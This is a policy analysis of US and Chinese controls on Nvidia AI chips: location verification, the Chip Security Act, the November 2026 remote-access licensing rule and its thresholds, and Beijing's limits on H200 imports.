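The form also asks for the buyer's address, telephone number and email, and for the user's name if that is someone else, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026). The form rules out export to any country, although US law lets people send a 5090 to many countries without a licence.

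TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* relies on the account of one customer, who described on Reddit buying a ready-built PC containing the card. Micro Center had not commented. Another buyer recalled a longer form at a different retailer in summer 2025. Micro Center's declaration follows federal advice on preventing diversion, but the government does not seem to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026).

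A smuggler can lie on the form or send several people to buy one card each. The form does not record the card's serial number, so it would not by itself link a 5090 found in Shenzhen to the person who bought it. It would probably be most useful in court, because a buyer who had signed it would find it hard to claim ignorance of the export rules.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would let regulators check where a chip is after the sale without travelling to it. It relies on a secret key, a long number unique to each chip. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and others can verify the signature without knowing the key.

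The check starts when a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The server verifies the signature and records how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A computer closer to the server can't answer for the chip because it doesn't have the key.

The delay then sets a maximum distance. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre, and no signal can go faster than light in a vacuum:

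Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Suppose a company claims that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the signed reply after 3 milliseconds:

Through fibre: 3 ÷ 2 × 200 = 300 kilometres

At the absolute limit: 3 ÷ 2 × 300 = 450 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light, and about 26 through fibre. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this a location "alibi" and applies the same principle to rented machines.

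If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away through fibre. That range includes Shenzhen, but the chip might still be in Johor, because a busy network or a roundabout route could have delayed the reply. A slow reply therefore fails to confirm where the chip is, but doesn't prove that it was diverted.

More landmarks can resolve uncertainty about the chip's location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of every one. If a server in Hong Kong also got a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 450 kilometres from Hong Kong, and practically all the land in that circle is in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes several ways of combining such measurements.

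*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export enforcement. Developers have already shown a basic version working on H100s. Nvidia is building its own version, optional for customers, starting with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year.

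### What the method misses

Using network delay to locate a chip is imprecise near borders. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research showing that the outer part of a network adds about 5 milliseconds, equivalent to 500 kilometres of fibre. A chip in Hanoi with that delay could not prove that it was outside China, because the Chinese city of Nanning is about 330 kilometres away. Placing landmark servers very close to data centres would help.

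An owner can easily slow a chip's replies to hide its location. Speeding them up is harder, but a fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer if the system judges distance by typical internet delays. A system that uses only the maximum physical signal speed prevents this, but its results are less precise. Anyone who takes control of a landmark server could also falsify its timings.

The method works only while the chip is switched on and connected to the landmark servers. It cannot locate a chip on a ship or in a warehouse, and a smuggler could avoid it by running the chips on a network cut off from the internet. If a chip never replied, investigators would still have a reason to visit, but only if a register lists where the chip should be.

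CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends combining these checks with physical inspections. It predicts that they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but warns that the method's weaknesses have received too little attention. It also recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is good advice, since Nvidia would otherwise be checking on its own customers.

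### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties then introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill covers chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090 and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Cards that Note 2 exempts from 3A090, probably including the RTX Pro 5500, therefore seem to fall outside the bill.

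The original bill gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses, which would give the secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits", so the law might not result in chips sending any signals.

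Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections give owners time to prepare. The replica servers in the Super Micro case support this objection. But the text does not forbid surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them.

Supporters want to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that an amendment to the Senate's version would include the bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their defence bills by mid-October.

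On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support makes passage more likely, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would encourage informants. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), but it still needed the House's approval. Informants can reveal what documents and signals don't show, such as a seller's employee helping a buyer to lie. Singapore's server fraud investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

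### The dispute over tracking

Supporters of the bill argue that if BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more exports and concentrate on suspicious ones. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the bill, says BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which helps smugglers. The November 2026 licence requirement for Southeast Asia strengthens this argument, because it burdens honest data centres as well as smugglers.

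Nvidia at first disputed the need for tracking by denying that there was evidence of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. It could hardly maintain that position after the Hao Global guilty pleas. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could "of course" track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it is plausible because Nvidia is developing the same technology.

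Nvidia's security objection is harder to dismiss. The company argued in August 2025 that hidden access routes ("backdoors") and remote off-switches would give hackers a way into its chips. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need neither and cannot reveal what a chip is computing. That is true of the signed exchange itself, but the software that answers the landmark servers would give attackers another target, and customers would have to trust that later updates did not add other functions.

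Chinese regulators have raised the same fear, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied having built them. The owner of a chip licensed for China would have no need to hide its location, but might still refuse to let it respond to servers run for a US agency. Mandatory checks could therefore hurt sales in China even while helping them in Malaysia.

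Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. The replies from a processor in Singapore would look the same whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

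## Can Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad?

Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips abroad in almost any quantity, provided the owner of the chips did not have a Chinese parent. Under a new US rule, sellers need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. Smaller rentals are still possible without a licence. Sellers also need a licence for most shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

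### Why renting was lawful

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands, but a rented chip stays in its owner's building. A developer in Beijing can send its data and program to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the finished weights. The only US control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

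BIS had long taken the same view. In January 2009 it advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions predate large language models, and BIS left them in place when it restricted AI chips in 2022. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of H100s even though it could not buy any.

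Two US measures set some limits, but neither stopped an ordinary commercial customer from renting chips in Malaysia. In May 2025, BIS warned that a data centre might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen their remote users and keep out unauthorised ones.

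### Subsidiaries and foreign owners

A Chinese company can use chips abroad through its own subsidiary, which buys the servers and gives the parent's engineers remote access. Alibaba's cloud division, for example, runs data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, though Alibaba doesn't publish how many restricted chips the data centres hold. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to deliver restricted chips to such a subsidiary.

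Chinese companies can instead rent chips in data centres that foreign companies own. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after lining up INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, as the customer. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan through Datasection, a Japanese company. Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia is probably the largest known example.

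| Owner and Chinese customer | Country | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, for INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Datasection, mostly for Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | 34,000 |
| Megaspeed, for Alibaba and perhaps others | mainly Malaysia | up to 86,000 | up to 190,000 |

The Megaspeed row uses the number of chips that Nvidia reportedly found at Megaspeed's sites, converted at about 2.2 H100-equivalents per chip. This rate assumes the same mix of models as Epoch AI's estimate for the missing chips.

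### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The three cases add up to at most 230,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half of the most likely total for smuggled chips. The true amount could be lower, because Alibaba may have used only some of Megaspeed's servers, or much higher, because data centres and their customers rarely publish contracts.

The US government does not seem to have a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad either. In August 2026 it was still mapping how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had drawn attention to the practice. BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced its new rule in November, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing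 Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The largest published figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server:

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 million H100s

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher. But the wording suggests the figure covers chips that are physically in China, so it is unclear whether it includes any rented ones. Adding it to the estimates of smuggling could also count the same chips twice.

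### The guidance of May 2026

The guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed the existing law on subsidiaries. Sellers still needed the licence required since November 2023, wherever outside the United States the subsidiary was. The guidance also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests that BIS thought some sellers had misread the law.

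The guidance did not address foreign chip owners with Chinese customers. A seller needed a licence to deliver one H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to deliver 10,000 to a Malaysian company that planned to rent them all to Alibaba. The guidance may even have encouraged Chinese companies to rent, because it made clear that buying through a subsidiary required a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

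BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply a chip, depending on how the data centre will use it. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule less precisely, as treating remote access as an export.

A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a restricted chip will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. The data centre can be in any foreign country. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. Indirect access also counts, such as when an intermediary rents the chips and sublets them to a Chinese developer. BIS reviews applications case by case.

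The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers later. US regulations define a "transfer" within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user. If a Thai company switches 1,000 H100s from local customers to a Chinese developer, it has made a transfer and needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

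A separate licence requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the required monthly reports are filed. The exemption does not apply to the data-centre requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips for its American customers without a licence but needs one to receive chips for a large Chinese customer.

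| Delivery | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | yes | Chinese parent |
| 500 H100s to a Japanese owner, for Chinese customers | no | below the threshold |
| 1,000 H100s to a Japanese owner, for Chinese customers | yes | above the threshold |
| 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian owner, for local customers | yes | destination |
| 1,000 H100s to an American owner in Malaysia, for local customers | no | US headquarters, with reports |
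| 1,000 H100s to an American owner in Malaysia, for Chinese customers | yes | above the threshold |

The data-centre requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

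### What 12,000,000 of TPP amounts to

The threshold can be converted into chips by dividing it by each chip's TPP. Each B300 in Nvidia's eight-chip servers performs about 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second:

H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers

TPP of a B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

B300s: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 chips, or just under 28 servers

The limit is tighter for the B300 in practice, because TPP uses a chip's highest result and the B300 gets its highest at 4 bits, a precision of little use for most training. At 16 bits, 220 B300s are only about two thirds as fast as 760 H100s.

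Both limits are small compared with the reported deals. Measured by TPP, Indosat's servers are nearly eight times the threshold, and Datasection's 15,000 chips are about 45 times the threshold. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's mark for a powerful model.

The same 760 H100s would be quite useful for inference. Kimi K3 fits on three eight-chip H100 servers, so 760 chips could run about 30 copies of it. They could also fine-tune models or train small ones. The threshold therefore seems aimed mainly at large-scale training, although the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is also concerned about chips being used to run advanced models.

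### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres" so that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster defines linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose an operator rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in each of two buildings in Johor:

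Each building: 500 × 15,800 = 7,900,000

Both together: 15,800,000

The buildings exceed the threshold only if they work as one system, because each is under it on its own. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

### The 90-day term

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". New deals above the threshold need a licence immediately. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can be completed by 21 December under certain conditions.

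The threat in the 90-day provision concerns future supplies, so it should work well on a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less well on one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS could still put the second kind of company on the Entity List, which would cut it off from spare parts.

### Nvidia's limits and the shipment halt

Nvidia itself had already required its cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their income outside China. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes this limit slightly differently, as a refusal to sell to customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

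Nvidia's limit is a share, while the government's is a fixed amount, so the two can give very different results. A company with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, about 22 times what the new rule allows without a licence. A small company that rented all of its 400 H100s to Chinese customers would exceed Nvidia's limit but stay well below the government's threshold.

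After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told cloud providers that they would not supply any GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to two people cited by CNBC. This is stricter than the law requires, but a seller can check compliance with a complete ban more easily than it can check a running total of TPP. The seller also loses little by refusing these orders while other customers are waiting for chips.

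On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia declined to comment (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries*). Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

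### First effects

Chinese companies expected the rule. A week before it took effect, Reuters reported that some had contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) stresses that the report relied on three unnamed people. Anyone who signed a large contract before the rule took effect may have gained only three months, because existing services also need a licence by February.

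Data centres in the region lost both customers and supplies. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and says that banks have put related loans on hold. If that sum represents three-year contracts at $4 per chip-hour, it would cover:

Rent per chip: 3 × 8,760 hours × $4 ≈ $105,000

Chips: $12.58 billion ÷ $105,000 ≈ 120,000

At $8 an hour, it would be 60,000. Both numbers are large compared with the Indosat and Datasection deals. Some of the lost business may not have involved Chinese customers, though, since the shipment halt affected everyone in four countries.

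Stan reports that Asian data centres have begun courting American buyers and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in the month to 26 November. The drop is modest, perhaps because other customers took up some of the capacity. It is also an early figure, since the rule had been in force for only a week and existing Chinese customers did not have to leave until February.

### The case for the rule

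The main argument for the rule is consistency. BIS already required a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and it calls the new control "a logical extension" of that policy. A model trained on rented H100s in Malaysia can be just as useful to China's military as one trained on H100s in Shenzhen, so if the original controls make sense, exempting rentals of 15,000 chips is hard to justify.

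Customers who rent from a well-run data centre get thousands of connected chips and engineers to repair them. Gaming cards, by contrast, have slow links to each other, and smuggled servers come without Nvidia's support. For training large models, renting was probably the most valuable kind of access that Chinese companies had outside China.

Enforcement should also be easier than with smuggling. An operator can't move or hide a large data centre and usually wants to buy more chips, so BIS can threaten its future supply without having to find a particular server in China.

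### Splitting and hiding

A Chinese developer could respond by renting just under 760 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. It would have nearly 7,600 in all, and no owner would be over the threshold. The provision on linked data centres would probably not apply to unconnected owners, and each could truthfully say that it didn't know about the other rentals.

This would work badly for training because the chips would have to exchange gradients over long distances between ten networks, and connecting the sites closely enough to do so might make them "linked". It would work well for inference, since the developer could send each user's request to whichever site was free. The developer could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning at separate sites. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move their training to China and run inference overseas, which would fit this pattern.

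The developer could also hide its identity. An apparently local company could rent the chips and sublet them, and its registration might reveal as little about the people behind it as Swiftdata's registration revealed about the people behind Megaspeed. The rule requires data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a small operator may lack the means to trace ownership through a chain of companies. The recommender exemption creates a similar problem, because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and the chips' owner cannot easily tell how they are being used without inspecting the customer's work.

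### Is the rule lawful?

For years, BIS issued opinions telling companies that cloud computing was outside its regulations, and some of them built data centres on that basis. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that followed the old opinions could reasonably complain if BIS now treated it as a violator for having done so.

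It is also unclear whether BIS has the authority to issue the rule. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export-control law to remote access. An opponent could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. BIS has a fairly good answer, because the rule controls the supply and use of chips, which the law already covers. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it. BIS's answer is weakest for chips that owners bought lawfully and have been renting to the same Chinese customer all along, since neither the use nor the user has changed.

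The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS now has to interpret and enforce a complicated text that other officials drafted, though this does not make the rule unlawful. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 and are likely to challenge the threshold and the definition of linked data centres.

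### Cost and lost influence

The country requirement is the most burdensome part of the rule for companies with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian hospital group that wants 16 H100s for its own research now needs a US licence, while an American company in Malaysia does not. This gives American cloud companies an advantage, which Southeast Asian governments may well resent. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could also face import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system.

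Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling chips in China would keep the country dependent on US technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The same reasoning applies to renting, because a Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them and has more reason to adapt that software to Chinese chips if it loses access. But Washington benefits from this dependence only if it is prepared to cut off access at some point, and until then the developer gets the computing power.

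For Washington, renting has one advantage over selling, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer within minutes but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. BIS could use its case-by-case reviews to allow some large rentals on condition that the owner identifies the customer, keeps records and ends access on request. Such licences would preserve some business and influence, but BIS would need enough staff to check that owners kept to the terms.

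## What happened when Washington allowed sales and Beijing refused them?

From August 2025 to November 2026, Beijing limited Nvidia's lawful sales of data-centre chips to China more tightly than Washington did. Over about six months in 2026, US officials approved exports of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, but Chinese authorities let several large companies import only about 10,000 H200s each. Washington still set the limit for anything much faster than the H200, because it refused licences for those chips by default.

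### A sale needs two permissions

A lawful shipment of a restricted chip needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and clearance from Chinese customs. When both governments refuse a chip, sales figures can't show which refusal mattered. When only one refuses, its refusal is what limits sales, as long as customers still want the chip on the terms offered.

| Period | Chip | US rule | Chinese instruction | Nvidia's reported sales to China | Constraint |
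|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to 8 April 2025 | H20 | no licence needed | no firm ban | $4.6bn | Washington's speed limits |
| 9 April to July 2025 | H20 | licence needed, none granted | no firm ban | none in the quarter to July | Washington |
| August to October 2025 | H20 | licences, with a 15% payment | avoid buying | about $50m in the quarter | mostly Beijing |
| September 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D | no licence, according to Nvidia | stop tests and orders | not published | Beijing and weak demand |
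| January to July 2026 | H200 | case-by-case licences | no imports without approval | under $0.9bn in the quarter to July | Beijing |
| May 2026 onwards | RTX 5090 D V2 | no licence needed | reported import refusal, disputed | not published | unclear |
| August to October 2026 | H200 | up to 100,000 per company | about 10,000 per company | $2.4bn in the quarter | Beijing |
| From 17 November 2026 | H200 | case-by-case licences | no large imports | none forecast | Nvidia's own halt |

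Chinese officials gave most of these instructions privately, so that column rests on press reports.

### The H20

Washington cut off H20 sales to China on 9 April 2025. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips since late January and could not deliver another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended. It told investors to expect about $8 billion in lost H20 sales the following quarter, and then reported none to Chinese customers. Chinese companies had been stockpiling the chip until the day of the ban, so Washington's decision explains nearly all of this drop.

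In mid-July Nvidia said Washington had promised to grant licences. A few weeks later President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Nvidia later told investors that the government had not published any regulation setting out the payment.

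Beijing's resistance began before the licences arrived. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July over the alleged tracking and shutdown functions. In August, according to press reports, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October:

Share of the quarterly sales Nvidia had expected before the ban: $50 million ÷ $8 billion ≈ 0.6%

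Sales did not recover when US permission returned, even though the chip and the customers were the same as in the spring. Beijing's refusal was one of several causes. The licences came partway through the quarter, some buyers still had stock, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, also blamed stronger Chinese competitors. The other factors might have halved sales, but they can hardly explain a fall of more than 99%.

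### The RTX Pro 6000D

The RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful workstation card that Nvidia made for China in 2025, is a weaker test of Beijing's power. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

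But demand for the card was already low, partly because companies were hoping for better chips. According to Reuters, it also cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and performed worse than the ordinary RTX 5090, which Chinese buyers could get from smugglers for less than half that price. The instruction probably stopped some purchases, but the card might have sold poorly without it.

### Washington's conditions for the H200

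In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with a rule dated 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

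The H200 is well under both limits, at 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 54,000, is far over. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half the total TPP the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.

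The buyer must also not be a military or weapons user or give such users remote access to the chips, and the exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must promise not to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could prevent Alibaba, which runs a cloud business, from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. The restriction is a condition of the licence and does not apply to model weights in general.

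Finally, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment on US soil. At the same time, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way abroad, and the law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the easier licensing appears to be tied to paying it. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States, incur the duty and pass the test before it goes to China. If Nvidia shipped it directly to Shenzhen, the presumption of denial would still apply. Collecting the money on import also avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the H20 payment.

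### The licences BIS granted

By May 2026 BIS had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the group of licensed buyers was growing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If so, slow paperwork in Washington probably doesn't explain the lack of deliveries.

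The full numbers became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records under the Export Control Reform Act. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast is a leading critic of these sales, but the figures come from government files.

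BIS had therefore approved about 26% of the chips requested. The cap on exports may explain some of the gap:

US shipments needed to send 879,000 chips to China: 879,000 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.8 million

US shipments needed to send 3.4 million: 3,400,000 ÷ 0.5 = 6.8 million

Some applications may also have overlapped or still been pending. If Beijing had opened its border completely, Washington would again have set the limit, at 879,000 chips.

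The committee objected to the buyers as well as the numbers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four companies highlighted in its report, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Approving sales to them does not necessarily violate the January rule's ban on military users, because BIS applies its own definition of a military user, which a company on the Pentagon's list may not meet. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with sales. This allegation concerns the applications and does not establish that any chips were diverted.

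### What China's authorities admitted

In the week that the US rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the H200 in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first large batch, but large deliveries did not follow. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. He can only have meant data-centre chips, since Nvidia was still selling compliant cards there.

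Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The same month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but were to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

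The first sizeable deliveries followed in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington allowed them, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators wanted them to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland.

By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

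| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked BIS to approve | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | more than 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s Beijing might approve, as reported in July | under 200,000 |
| H200s that several large companies received | about 10,000 each |

Nvidia's revenue provides a check on the deliveries. Its licensed sales were under $0.9 billion in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip:

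Chips sold: $3.3 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 110,000 at most

Value of the chips in Hong Kong: 600,000 × $30,000 = $18 billion

If the ten companies approved by May had each received 10,000, the total would be 100,000, so the two sources agree fairly well. The number that lawfully entered the mainland is probably between 20,000 (the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent) and 110,000.

The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with the accounts. Nvidia can't have recorded sales of most of those chips, so it or its partners probably still owned them. Nvidia would also have owed the 25% US duty on them, a huge bill for unsold goods. The estimate comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. However, the Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made mostly for Chinese customers.

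If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong had as much computing power as the most likely estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

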